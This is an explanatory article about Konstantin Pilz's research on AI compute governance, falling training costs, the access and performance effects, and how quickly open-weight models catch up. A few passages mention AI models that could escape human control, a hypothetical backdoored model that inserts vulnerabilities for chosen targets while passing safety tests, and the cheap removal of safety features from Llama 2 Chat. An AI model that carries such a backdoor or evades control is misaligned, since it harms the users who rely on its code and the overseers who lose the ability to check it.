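# Konstantin Pilz's Research on Compute Efficiency, the Spread of AI Capabilities, and Data Centers

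## Who Konstantin Pilz is and why computing power matters for AI policy

Konstantin Pilz is a researcher who studies the computing power behind artificial intelligence (AI), including its cost, ownership, and electricity use, and what changes when developers use it more efficiently. The subject matters to governments because the most capable AI models take thousands of expensive chips to build. Knowing who has the chips gives a rough idea of who can build such models, and controlling the chips gives some influence over what gets built. His best-known paper, *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), written with Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown, examines how efficiency gains complicate this. The cost of reaching any given level of performance keeps falling, which lets more developers reach it (the access effect) but also gives the biggest spenders better performance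 for their money (the performance effect).

Pilz holds a bachelor's degree in biology from Leipzig University. He worked on the governance of AI hardware as a research assistant at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), according to *Konstantin Pilz*, his staff page at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). He then became a graduate research assistant at CSET while a candidate for a master's degree in security studies at Georgetown. By February 2025 he was a research assistant at RAND, an American policy research institute, according to Just Security's author page *Konstantin F. Pilz*. This is his last documented post. His latest documented publication is Chan, Smith and colleagues' *Full Stack* (2025), a five-author work on China's industrial policy for AI that he co-wrote and RAND released on 26 June 2025.

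### Chips, operations and scaling laws

"Compute" means the computing power that developers use to train or run AI models. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024), Pilz and 18 co-authors count compute as one of three technical inputs to AI. The other two are data, which models learn from, and algorithms, the procedures that turn data into a working model. Skilled people have to supply and combine all three.

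Compute comes from AI chips. The first were graphics processing units (GPUs), which were designed to draw images on a screen, and researchers adopted them for neural networks around 2010 to 2012. Current AI chips have special units for multiplying matrices, very fast memory, and support for short number formats that trade exactness for speed.

Developers use these chips to train models and to run them. Training adjusts a model's internal parameters, or weights, as the model processes an enormous amount of data. For a leading model, this takes thousands of chips working together. Running one copy of the finished model, called inference, takes far fewer, perhaps a few dozen. But inference uses most AI compute overall because popular models answer millions of people. Google estimated that inference took 60 percent of the energy it spent on machine learning from 2019 to 2021. The difference between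 the chips needed to train a model and to run a copy matters for policy because someone who obtains a trained model can use it without paying to train it.

Researchers measure training compute in FLOP (floating-point operations), which are single steps of arithmetic, and the speed of a chip or cluster in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Nvidia's H100, a leading chip when Sastry and colleagues wrote, has a peak speed of about 990 trillion FLOP/s, and they assume that chips run at 30 percent of their peak in real use. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, a figure that American regulators later made important, would occupy 20,000 H100s for about 195 days. Those chips and their servers would draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting storage or cooling, so they need a data center, an industrial building with heavy power and cooling equipment that can cost billions of dollars. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*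 (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) identifies Colossus, a 200,000-chip system owned by Elon Musk's company xAI, as the leader in March 2025. On the same 30 percent assumption, Colossus could finish the run in under three weeks.

Why would anyone pay for this? The main reason is a set of regularities that researchers call scaling laws. When developers train similar models with more and more compute, the models' error falls along a smooth curve, roughly of the form

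L = a · C⁻ᵇ

where L is the error (for a language model, a measure of how badly it predicts the next word), C is the training compute, and a and b are positive constants that researchers fit to experiments. Multiplying compute by a given factor always cuts the error by the same proportion, wherever the developer starts. If b were 0.05, say, ten times the compute would lower the error by about 11 percent. The returns are dependable, but each further step costs ten times as much as the one before. Later work changed the estimated shape of the curves without changing the conclusion that scale pays.

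Sastry and colleagues report that the compute used to train notable models doubled about every six months from 2010, growing about 350 million-fold in 13 years. Hardware price performance, the number of operations that one dollar buys, doubled only every two to two and a half years, a less than 100-fold increase over the same period. Almost all the growth therefore came from developers spending more on larger clusters.

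Scaling laws predict a model's score rather than its capabilities, the things it can do in the world, and this weakness matters for policy. A model's success at a particular task can jump suddenly while its overall error falls smoothly. Some researchers attribute part of the jump to all-or-nothing scoring, in which an almost correct answer to a math problem earns nothing. Others reply that getting the answer right is what matters in practice, and that it is hard to identify in advance a smoother measure that would predict this. Either way, a regulator who knows how much compute went into a model can estimate its general strength well but can't reliably predict any specific danger.

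### Why compute is easier to govern than other inputs

Governments had already begun to use compute as a policy tool when Sastry and colleagues published their paper in February 2024. In October 2022, for instance, the United States barred sales of the chips most relevant to AI to Chinese organizations. Sastry and colleagues set out to explain why compute suits policy and what else governments could do with it. Pilz is one of the paper's 19 authors but not one of its eight primary authors. According to a note on the first page, authorship does not imply agreement with every claim, and the authors differ widely over which of the policies they describe would be desirable. The arguments are therefore the group's, but those about data centers and falling costs draw on Pilz's earlier research.

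The case for feasibility rests on four properties of compute, the first of which is that it is detectable. A cluster of tens of thousands of chips fills a large building, draws as much power as a town, and needs permits, and most such buildings show up in satellite images. However, an owner could put a data center underground. Satellite images also don't show what the machines inside a building are doing, and most large data centers do ordinary computing.

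Compute is also excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, which is not true of ideas. The American government tried to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm, in the 1970s but failed because anyone can easily copy a published method. Compute is quantifiable as well. An inspector can count chips and look up their speed, whereas nobody has a comparable measure of a research team's talent.

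The last property is a concentrated supply chain. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, had about 90 percent of the contract market for the most advanced chips in 2020. TSMC depends on lithography machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, makes. Nvidia had more than 90 percent of the data center GPU market when the paper appeared. Rules for a few firms can therefore cover most of the world's AI chips. These market shares could change, but new entrants would need years of work and billions of dollars.

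One objection to regulating compute is that governments usually regulate how people use a product, not what goes into it. Sastry and colleagues expect rules on the use of AI too, but they doubt that such rules could contain the worst risks. Single copies of a model run on so little hardware that regulators would struggle to find them all, and thieves could steal a model that its developer never released. If a model designed a new pathogen, the design could also spread even if few people had access to the model. This argument depends on the premise that some future models will be that dangerous. Sastry and colleagues accept that the case for acting before anyone has done anything wrong is much weaker for ordinary harms, and they would reserve compute controls for risks of harm too large for anyone to compensate afterwards.

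### Visibility, allocation and enforcement

Sastry and colleagues sort the possible policies by what they would help a government do.

*Visibility* means knowing who is developing powerful AI. The clearest example is Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. It required American companies to notify the government of any training run above 10²⁶ operations (10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data), share the results of safety tests, and report large computing clusters. No publicly known model had crossed the general threshold when the paper came out. Thirteen months later, as the Colossus figures show, one known machine could cross it in under three weeks. A fixed threshold goes out of date quickly at that pace, and the paper recommends that regulators review their thresholds at least once a year.

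*Allocation* means changing who gets compute and for what. Private companies hold most of it, so academics cannot run many of the experiments needed to check those companies' claims. The National AI Research Resource in the United States is meant to narrow this gap by giving researchers outside the big companies access to computing power. Governments can provide such access by buying time on commercial clouds, which is quick but strengthens the largest cloud providers. They can instead build public machines, which requires new institutions and expertise.

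*Enforcement* means making sure the rules are followed, and the ideas for it are more speculative. One is a license stored on the chip. A small secure processor would hold a digital certificate that a regulator would renew periodically. If the certificate expired, the chip would slow down or stop. A government could then allow chips to be exported and still cut off a buyer who broke the terms, whereas today's export controls can only block the sale. According to the paper, nobody has shown such mechanisms to be feasible or secure.

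### What could go wrong

Much of the paper is about the damage these policies could do, including to privacy. Because people use computers for almost everything, a cloud company that reports on its customers may expose private information or trade secrets. A regulator that gathered the plans of every leading developer would be a target for foreign spies and commercial rivals.

The authors worry at least as much about concentration of power. Anyone who can switch off chips remotely, veto a training run or decide which firms may buy hardware has power over an entire industry. Powerful companies might capture the regulator, hackers might take over the off switch, and an oppressive government might use the same tools to entrench itself.

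Their main safeguard is to exempt small-scale computing. This looks practical because data center AI chips made up less than 1 percent of high-end chips in 2022 and about one in 400,000 of all chips, according to an estimate whose method Heim and Pilz published separately. The price of computing also supports this approach. Sastry and colleagues put the price of renting 10²⁶ operations at no less than $100 million, but that floor is too low. Their own assumptions, including a rental price of about $5.60 per chip-hour, give roughly $520 million; $100 million is closer to the price of the 2 × 10²⁵ operations they cite for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. The higher price strengthens their case because it puts the threshold even further beyond the reach of a university or a small company.

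The limits of compute as a policy tool are harder to fix. Some specialized models need little of it. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took less than 10²³ operations to train. Changing a model after training can take even less. Researchers used one GPU and $200 to remove the safety features of Llama 2 Chat, a Meta model whose weights anyone could download. "Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence" compares AI chips with uranium, which governments have tracked for decades with fair success. It concedes that the comparison fails for published model weights, because anyone who has them can skip the expensive training, whereas someone with a published bomb design still needs uranium. Buyers also evade controls by smuggling chips or renting them abroad, and an embargo gives a country a strong incentive to build its own supply chain.

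Falling costs, the subject of Pilz's 2023 paper, also limit what compute policy can do. If the compute needed for a given capability shrinks every year, a rule about large clusters can delay the spread of that capability but cannot prevent it. Sastry and colleagues suggest that compute policy may mostly affect when and to whom capabilities become available, and that societies would have to use the delay to prepare defenses.

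### Main publications

Pilz wrote nearly all of his work with others. The main publications, and the question that each one addresses, are:

- *Compute at Scale* (2023), with Lennart Heim: what are data centers, and how many are large enough to matter for AI?
- *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), with Heim and Nicholas Brown: who gains when training gets cheaper?
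- *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Sastry and colleagues: why is compute a useful lever for AI policy, and what are the dangers of using it?
- *AI's Power Requirements Under Exponential Growth* (2025), with Yusuf Mahmood and Heim: the question is the headline of RAND's newsletter item *How Much Power Will AI Systems Need?* (2025).
- *Possible Options for Unlocking and Securing U.S. Energy for AI Production* (2025), by Mahmood, Byrd and colleagues (2025): what should the American government do first to supply that power?
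- *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by Pilz and colleagues: how fast are the largest AI systems growing, and who owns them?
- *Full Stack* (2025), by Chan and colleagues: what is Beijing doing to support its AI industry, and will it work?

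## How falling training costs spread capabilities while leaders stay ahead

The cost of training a model to a fixed standard falls every year. Training a program to correctly label 93 percent of the images in ImageNet, a standard test collection, took more than $1,000 of computing in 2017 but only $5 by 2021. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic reported matching it for a tenth of the price. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown start from these figures and build a simple model of who gains from falling costs. They published a shorter version, without the equations, at the AAAI conference in 2025.

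### One curve, two effects

The model follows money through two conversions. A developer spends i dollars on training compute. Hardware price performance, f_h, converts the dollars into a budget of b operations, and algorithmic efficiency, f_a, converts the operations into performance, p:

b = f_h(i)

p = f_a(b)

Putting the first equation into the second gives compute efficiency, f_c, which links spending directly to performance:

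p = f_c(i) = f_a(f_h(i))

Both f_h and f_a improve with time. Next year the same dollars will buy more operations, and the same operations will produce a better model, so f_c improves as well. The equations assume that the developer has enough training data to use the compute.

When performance is plotted against spending, f_c is a rising curve, and better efficiency shifts it up and to the left. A given level of performance then costs less, which is the access effect, and a given budget buys more performance, which is the performance effect. Both effects come from the same shift, so they occur together wherever the curve still rises.

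Pilz and his co-authors credit the idea to Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020), in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, who asked whether AI firms with little data would catch up with data-rich ones if models could learn from fewer examples. Among the forms they described, such an improvement could act like a fixed amount of extra data, turning f(d) into f(d + c), or like a multiplier, turning f(d) into f(a · d). A million extra examples would help a firm that has a thousand far more than one that has a billion, whereas a multiplier would leave the ratio between them unchanged. Cheaper chips act as a multiplier, and the simplest way to model better algorithms is to treat them as one too. A developer that outspends a rival a thousandfold therefore still has a thousand times the rival's effective compute (operations adjusted for the quality of the algorithms) after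 both have become more efficient.

### Three developers and Capability X

Pilz, Heim and Brown imagine three kinds of developer to show how a capability spreads. A large compute investor spends heavily to advance the frontier. A secondary actor, such as a company adding AI to its products, can afford a substantial training run but isn't trying to lead. A compute-limited actor might be an academic or a hobbyist. Any model above a certain performance level has "Capability X", and at the start nobody can afford to train one.

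The large investor crosses the threshold after the first efficiency improvement, the secondary actor after the second, and the individual after the third. By then the large investor's models are far above the threshold and may have capabilities that no one else's models have. This example assumes that budgets stay constant, everyone gets the same efficiency gains, and developers can use only the models they train themselves. The paper later relaxes all three assumptions. The last one fails whenever a company rents out a model or publishes its weights.

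The paper's curves are conceptual and not fitted to data, and the authors say the slopes are not empirical claims. The model therefore predicts the order in which developers reach Capability X but not how long each one waits.

### A worked example

The paper cites estimates that a dollar buys twice as many operations every two years and that algorithms need half as many operations every nine months. The second estimate comes from research on image recognition between 2012 and 2022. At these rates, hardware improves by a factor of 2^(1/2), or 1.41, each year, and algorithms by 2^(12/9), or 2.52. Together, they raise compute efficiency about 3.6-fold a year. The paper's price examples imply similar rates of at least 3.8-fold a year for ImageNet and about 3.2-fold for GPT-3.

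If the cost of training a model to a given level of capability falls 3.6-fold a year, a result that costs $100 million today will cost $5 million in about 2.4 years and $100,000 in about 5.4 years. If the leader keeps spending $100 million, a developer with $100,000 always trails by 5.4 years. But if the leader's spending doubles every year, it will be over $4 billion by the time the small developer matches the original model. Matching the leader's newest model would then take the small developer more than eight years, so it would be further behind than at the start.

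Estimates of spending growth range from slower than the example's yearly doubling to much faster. The paper cites an estimate that large investors doubled their spending on training compute every two years. It also reports that GPT-4 cost up to $100 million in 2023, which implies growth of about 2.8-fold a year since GPT-3. In November 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that compute spending was growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, though these totals are not for training alone. Fourfold growth would lengthen the lag in the example to 11.4 years. It would also require the leader to spend nearly $190 billion on one training run, so such growth can't continue for long.

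Training costs also fall less smoothly than these rates suggest. The 2025 conference version notes that algorithmic gains usually arrive as separate inventions. A small developer might therefore see little change in price for years and then a sharp drop.

### Does the lead shrink?

We need a scaling law to estimate how much better the leader's model is, because a lead in years doesn't measure that. Suppose a model's excess loss (the part of its error that more compute can still remove) follows a power law with an exponent of 0.05. A developer with a thousand times the budget then has 1,000^(−0.05), or about 0.71, times the small developer's excess loss. The table sets the small developer's starting excess loss at 1.

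| | Small developer | Leader | Ratio | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| After 5.4 years, constant budgets | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| After 5.4 years, leader's budget doubling yearly | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.29 |

With constant budgets, the ratio never changes but the absolute gap shrinks. If the leader doubles its budget every year, the gap stays at about its original size for these 5.4 years, then shrinks to about 0.18 after 20 years.

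This narrowing is the basis of the main challenge to the idea of a lasting lead, which comes from Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*. They compare a "meek" developer, who spends $1,000 on every training run, with one who starts at $1,000 and increases spending about 3.6-fold a year. Both benefit from hardware that improves by a factor g_h of 1.4 a year and algorithms that improve by a factor g_a of 2.8. If g_i is the growth in the leader's spending, C₀ the starting compute, and A and α the constants of the scaling law, the difference in loss after t years is

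gap(t) = A[(g_a · g_h)^t · C₀]^(−α) − A[(g_a · g_h · g_i)^t · C₀]^(−α)

The first term is the meek model's excess loss and the second is the leader's. The gap between them starts at zero and grows at first. It eventually closes because both terms shrink toward zero, leaving the leader less and less error to remove. With an exponent of 0.155, the gap peaks at about 0.2 after a little over three years and falls to about 0.03 by year 15. With an older estimate of 0.057, the peak comes around year nine or ten. In either case, exponential spending gives the leader only a temporary advantage on this measure.

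The evidence from real models is mixed. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson found that models costing $0.50 to $1 per million tokens (word fragments) to run were quickly catching up with the best models at any price. But a model that is cheap to run may have been expensive to train. When they used model size as a rough proxy for training compute, the gap looked constant or growing, and they called the data inconclusive. They limit their argument to models that learn from a fixed body of human text, and are unsure whether it holds for models that learn by trial and error or from AI-generated data.

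### When a small gap still matters

Pilz, Heim and Brown had already accepted that quickly diminishing returns would erode the leaders' advantage. The two papers differ more on how much a given difference in performance matters than on the mathematics.

Smaller developers catch up with the leader when performance reaches a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s, and further progress hardly matters. A ceiling can also be practical, as with a voice-controlled device that needs to recognize only a few commands and gains nothing from understanding rare words. The leader's performance levels off in such cases, so the performance effect disappears while the access effect continues.

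Performance thresholds favor the leaders. A language model that can't produce coherent sentences is useless as a chatbot, but a slightly better one may support a business. If an efficiency gain lets only the largest investors cross such a threshold, they have little competition until the next gains arrive, even if their lead in measured loss is small.

In zero-sum competition, a small advantage can decide who wins almost everything. A trading firm profits from being a little faster than its rivals, and a lawyer needs only the stronger argument. Winner-takes-all effects, by contrast, can outlast the technical lead. A company that builds its chatbot into products people already use, as Google did with Bard, can keep its customers after competitors have caught up. This protects the company's market position but not its lead in capability.

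Tucker and colleagues give another reason why a shrinking performance gap can be misleading. A system that succeeds 99 percent of the time completes an average of 99 tasks before its first error, while one that succeeds 99.9 percent of the time completes 999. The success rates differ by less than one percentage point, but the second system can work unsupervised about ten times as long. Large firms may also earn more from the same improvement, since a 5 percent rise in user engagement is worth more to a company with more users.

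Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), the "Meek Models" group, generalized this point in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*. They proved that if compute grows exponentially, the gap always closes on a measure with an upper limit, such as the percentage of correct answers. On a measure with no upper limit, given some mild conditions on the shape of the curve, the gap closes only if the measure grows more slowly than log(log C), where C is compute. That is extremely slow growth, and many useful measures grow faster.

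One such measure is the length of the tasks a model can complete. If a task consists of many independent steps, the longest task a model can finish at a given success rate is roughly inversely proportional to its error rate per step. Suppose the error rate in the worked example is proportional to excess loss. With constant budgets, the small developer's task length grows from 1 to 1.41 over 5.4 years, and the leader's grows from 1.41 to 2.00. The gap in task length widens from 0.41 to 0.58, while the gap in loss shrinks from 0.29 to 0.21.

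Which measure is right depends on the user. Fogelson and colleagues contrast an engineer who checks an AI agent's code every few hours with one who wants to give the agent the longest possible job. The engineer who checks often will eventually see little difference between cheap and expensive models, but the other will keep paying for the leader's. Chess illustrates both cases, since any budget smartphone can now beat the world champion but would still lose to a stronger engine. Their framework does not cover contests in which only rank matters, where a leader could win every time by a tiny margin.

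This result supports a qualified version of the 2023 claim. If everyone has the same algorithms, a bigger budget buys a better model, so the leaders stay ahead. But their lead may lose its value, depending on the task, and Pilz and his co-authors made their claim conditional on better performance still being valuable.

### Secret algorithms

The model's assumption that everyone gets the same efficiency gains is also doubtful. OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms behind GPT-2 in 2019 but almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Google, Meta and Amazon design some of their own chips, which probably cost them less than outside customers pay. Pilz, Heim and Brown expect such private advances to widen the leaders' advantage. According to Fogelson and colleagues, secrecy would merely delay convergence on measures with an upper limit, provided that shared progress never stops completely.

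*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) separates the contributions of scale, shared progress and proprietary technology. It finds that proprietary methods make a difference, but matter less at the frontier than compute does. Leading developers therefore seem to stay ahead more because of money than because of secret methods. Proprietary methods matter more for building small, efficient models. Among major developers, the compute needed to reach a modest score on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold over the period covered, and proprietary and shared advances contributed about equally to such gains.

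### How fast are algorithms improving?

The worked example takes its rate of algorithmic progress from image recognition. For language models, a common estimate is a threefold improvement each year, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects several sources that give roughly that figure. These sources don't all measure the same thing, so they agree less than they appear to. One of them, *The Price of Progress* (2025), derives its threefold estimate from the falling price of running models, not training them.

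*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability. It uses three families of Meta's Llama models, each with its own fixed training recipe, to estimate how much capability increases with compute, and attributes the rest of the frontier's progress to better algorithms. Its central estimate is that the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, but the results from the three families ranged from 1-fold to 50-fold.

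The highest estimate, 60-fold a year, comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which tracks the models that reached each capability level with the least training compute so far. The figure depends on the author's subjective weighting of those levels. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post thought 60-fold a year was too high for catching up, but that threefold a year was too low. At the low end, Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, estimates about 1.6-fold a year when data and model size stay fixed.

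The next table applies these rates to the example, under the same assumption that hardware price performance doubles every two years. It also includes a 2.1-fold estimate from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025).

| Source of the algorithmic rate | Algorithmic gain per year | Combined with hardware | Years from $100 million to $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
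| Gundlach | 1.6× | 2.3× | 8.5 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1× | 3.0× | 6.3 |
| Worked example | 2.5× | 3.6× | 5.4 |
| *The Price of Progress* | 3× | 4.2× | 4.8 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6× | 8.5× | 3.2 |
| MIRI | 60× | 85× | 1.6 |

The uncertainty about hardware is small by comparison. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that price performance improves about 1.3-fold a year, which would lengthen the wait in the original example only from 5.4 to 5.8 years.

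The access effect depends on how quickly followers catch up, which favors the higher estimates. But some followers catch up through distillation, training a small model on a larger one's output, so they rely on the leader's spending as well as on better algorithms. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that better data may also account for much of the progress, and a developer without that data would not benefit.

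Gundlach and colleagues raise the more basic problem that an algorithm may help large training runs more than small ones. They compared the transformer, the design behind current language models, with its predecessor, the LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly poor loss, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extrapolating to 2023 budgets, they estimate a total gain of 3,360-fold since 2012, most of it from changes that work best at scale. For runs of 10¹⁶ operations, the gain may have been only 20-fold.

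Josephson (2025) reports a similar pattern in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* Three improvements that work at any scale gave his team a combined 3.5-fold gain on a small model, compared with the 10- to 50-fold gain he cites for the transformer at large scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* estimates that algorithmic efficiency doubles only about every 13 months for a budget fixed at 10¹⁸ operations. At that rate, the $100,000 developer would wait about seven years.

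If this pattern holds, efficiency gains are larger for larger training budgets. The curve in the 2023 model then becomes steeper as it shifts, which strengthens the performance effect for large investors and weakens the access effect for everyone else. However, $100,000 is not a small budget by the standards of these experiments. At the price that "Meek Models" assumes, it buys about 10²² operations, close to the 2023 budget for which Gundlach and colleagues estimate the 3,360-fold gain. A run of 10¹⁶ operations would cost about ten cents. The largest estimates are also extrapolated from models with fewer than 30 million parameters and are sensitive to how well the older design would have scaled.

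## What the model says about dangerous capabilities, and how it has fared

If developers reach new capabilities in order of budget, they will reach most of the dangerous ones in that order too. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown suggest that future models might automate cyberattacks, help design biological weapons, spread targeted disinformation or escape human control. They expect most such capabilities to appear first in general-purpose models that take a lot of compute to train, so a large compute investor will usually have them first. Other developers reach them later as training gets cheaper, even if the first developer never lets anyone else use its model.

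In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz call the time between the leader gaining a dangerous capability and secondary actors gaining it the "critical period", and they expect it to be short. Governments and companies can use it to prepare if someone has noticed the danger. Developers who don't test thoroughly may learn what a model can do only after the public has it. Preparation also never ends, because by the time a secondary actor has dangerous Capability X, the leader may have a more dangerous Capability Y.

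Some dangerous models may need little compute. The original version of AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, took only about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, roughly a thousandth of what GPT-3 took in the same year, and the authors warn that similar tools could help someone develop a biological weapon. Even the stricter threshold for biological models in Executive Order 14110, 10²³ operations, was a thousand times too high to catch a training run of that size. Because such tools take so little compute to train, there is not much reason to expect the developers with the most compute to build them first, and monitoring large clusters won't reveal who is building them.

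### Using the interval

Pilz, Heim and Brown want large compute investors to test their models for dangerous capabilities and assess the wider risks. Commercial incentives may discourage this, so they suggest that governments require developers to run such tests and share what they learn. With early warning, a government can restrict the other things an attacker needs. For example, companies that synthesize DNA could screen their orders, which might stop someone from making a pathogen even if they had instructions from a model.

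The leaders can also use their stronger models for defense. A model that finds security flaws can help software makers fix them before attackers find them with weaker models, and a company with many chips can run more copies of its model than an attacker can. This should work better against individuals than against a state whose models are nearly as good. Defense may also require access to sensitive networks or private messages, which carries risks. In some fields, attack may be easier than defense. For example, even a very capable protein predictor might not find a cure for a toxin that someone designed with a weaker one.

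Another proposal is to oversee the large clusters. Cloud companies could check who their biggest customers are, look for suspicious activity and shut down models that are causing harm. The authors say that oversight of the largest users can address the most severe risks "at least for a time", but only if those risks come from the most capable models. If algorithms improve 2.5-fold a year, as in the worked example, a result that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take 10²⁵ in about two and a half years, and a rule for runs above 10²⁶ will no longer cover it.

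For capabilities that heavily favor attackers, Pilz, Heim and Brown want governments to prepare stronger measures, including moratoria on specific research areas. Developers could share the weights of advanced models only with responsible researchers, or agree to pause together. A pause is easiest while few developers have the capability, but the access effect keeps increasing the number who would have to agree. The problem is worst for models that nobody can control. A leading developer might recognize the danger and never deploy such a model, but someone less careful will eventually be able to afford one. They concede that full control over the spread of these technologies "may remain an elusive goal".

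### What DeepSeek changed

The Chinese company DeepSeek soon gave critics a reason to doubt that large budgets still mattered. In December 2024 it released V3, a language model that matched GPT-4 on standard tests, and reported a training cost of about $5.6 million. In January 2025 it released R1, a "reasoning" model that works through a problem in steps before answering. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1. Nvidia's share price fell 17 percent on 27 January. Commentators were asking whether large-scale compute still mattered at all, according to *What DeepSeek r1 Means—and What It Doesn't* (Ball, 2025).

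Pilz and Heim replied in February 2025 with an essay in Just Security, *What DeepSeek Really Changes About AI Competition*. They considered V3's training cost unsurprising. The $5.6 million covered only the final training run and left out experiments, salaries and hardware purchases. Algorithmic advances were halving training costs every eight months and chips were improving too, so they estimated that a final run for a GPT-4-level model should by then cost around $3 million. A rougher check also puts V3 close to the trend. At their rate of algorithmic progress, and with hardware price performance doubling every two years, costs fall fourfold a year, which would take the $100 million reported for GPT-4 to about $6 million in two years. They were more impressed by R1, which DeepSeek offered at about 4 percent of o1's price, and thought the company might be leading in the efficiency of reasoning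 models.

Pilz and Heim believed that access had changed, because anyone could download DeepSeek's models. If Chinese companies became the main suppliers of open-weight models, users around the world might depend on software with built-in censorship or hidden flaws. A model could write secure code for most people but insert vulnerabilities for a chosen target, and standard safety tests might not catch it. They recommended stronger export controls, limits on Chinese open-weight models in critical American systems, and more research on detecting such backdoors.

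They also argued that DeepSeek's advances had made compute more important. Their first reason was the performance effect. American companies could apply the same efficiency gains to much larger clusters, and DeepSeek itself could have trained a better model with more chips. They added that reasoning models perform predictably better the longer they work on a problem. If AI systems take on the work of employees, the supply of compute could determine how many systems a company can run and how good they are.

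The argument about running models is the stronger of the two. Better algorithms let every chip do more useful work, which gives its owner a reason to want more chips. Under the performance effect, extra compute still produces a better model, but whether the leader's advantage grows depends on how it is measured, for example by loss or by task length.

Ball also rejected the idea that compute had stopped mattering, but he conceded more to the doubters. He thought the method behind o1 seemed fairly simple and that a good team could rediscover it without massive compute, since discovery "can be neither export controlled nor monopolized". He expected export controls to limit how many people Chinese companies could serve, but doubted they would stop any one company from matching a particular test score. On this view, compute matters a great deal for using AI but protects a technical lead less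 well than the 2023 model implies. Nathan Lambert later raised a similar difficulty in Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026). He found it surprising that the best closed models had not pulled further ahead of open-weight ones, given the differences in compute, though he thought the closed models were more robust than open ones with similar scores.

### How developers with less compute catch up

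Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines how developers with much less compute keep up with the leaders. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai) combined. DeepSeek-R1 probably took about a tenth of o1's training compute, though the figure for o1 is speculative. These developers can invent better methods, copy the leaders' methods, or distill the leaders' models (train on their output).

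Smaller developers are unlikely to close the gap through invention alone. Having less compute pushes them to find ways of saving it, but testing new ideas also takes compute, and most of AI companies' compute spending goes to experiments. The richest companies can also pay researchers more.

Copying methods is faster. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, and several companies built reasoning models within months of o1. But the leaders can copy too, especially from developers who publish their work. Even a follower who knew exactly what to do would need perhaps three months to train a new model, and the leaders would keep advancing in that time.

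Distillation helps followers more than leaders. About 4 billion tokens of text are enough to transfer much of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning ability to another model, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude models. The model being trained has to be fairly large, though. On AIME, a mathematics competition, R1 scored 79.8 percent, a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 percent, and one with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9 percent. Epoch tentatively concludes that distillation can reduce the compute a follower needs several-fold, but probably not the full tenfold.

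The White House said in April 2026 that models built through unauthorized distillation do not match the full performance of the originals. Lebovic (2026) replied in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that this was no longer consistently true, citing the hacking ability of Z.ai's GLM-5.1.

### How long the interval lasts

The lag of open-weight models roughly measures the interval, because anyone can use a capability once a developer has published a model that has it. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted the days between a publicly available proprietary model first reaching a score on a common index and the release of each major open-weight model with the same score. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. It was still the leading open-weight model on 3 December,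 93 days after a proprietary model had first reached its score. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind at release. Earlier lags included 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and 130 days for DeepSeek-R1, so the lag shows no steady trend.

Other measures give somewhat longer lags. On Epoch AI's general index, the average lag since January 2026 is four months. *How far behind are open models?* compares scores on 17 tests and finds a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune their models to public tests, deliberately or not, so the shorter figures may understate the lag. All these measures also count from when a company releases a model. Leading developers may have had the capability privately for some time before then, which gives them longer to prepare if they use that time.

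Cheaper training alone cannot easily explain such short lags. At the worked example's 3.6-fold annual gain in compute efficiency, a developer with a constant budget one-tenth of the leader's would need 1.8 years to match the leader's current model. If the follower also tripled its budget every year, it would still need almost a year. Compute efficiency rises only about 1.5-fold in four months, so other factors must explain the rest of the catch-up, such as copying, better algorithms developed by the follower, or a gap in training compute that is smaller than the gap in total spending.

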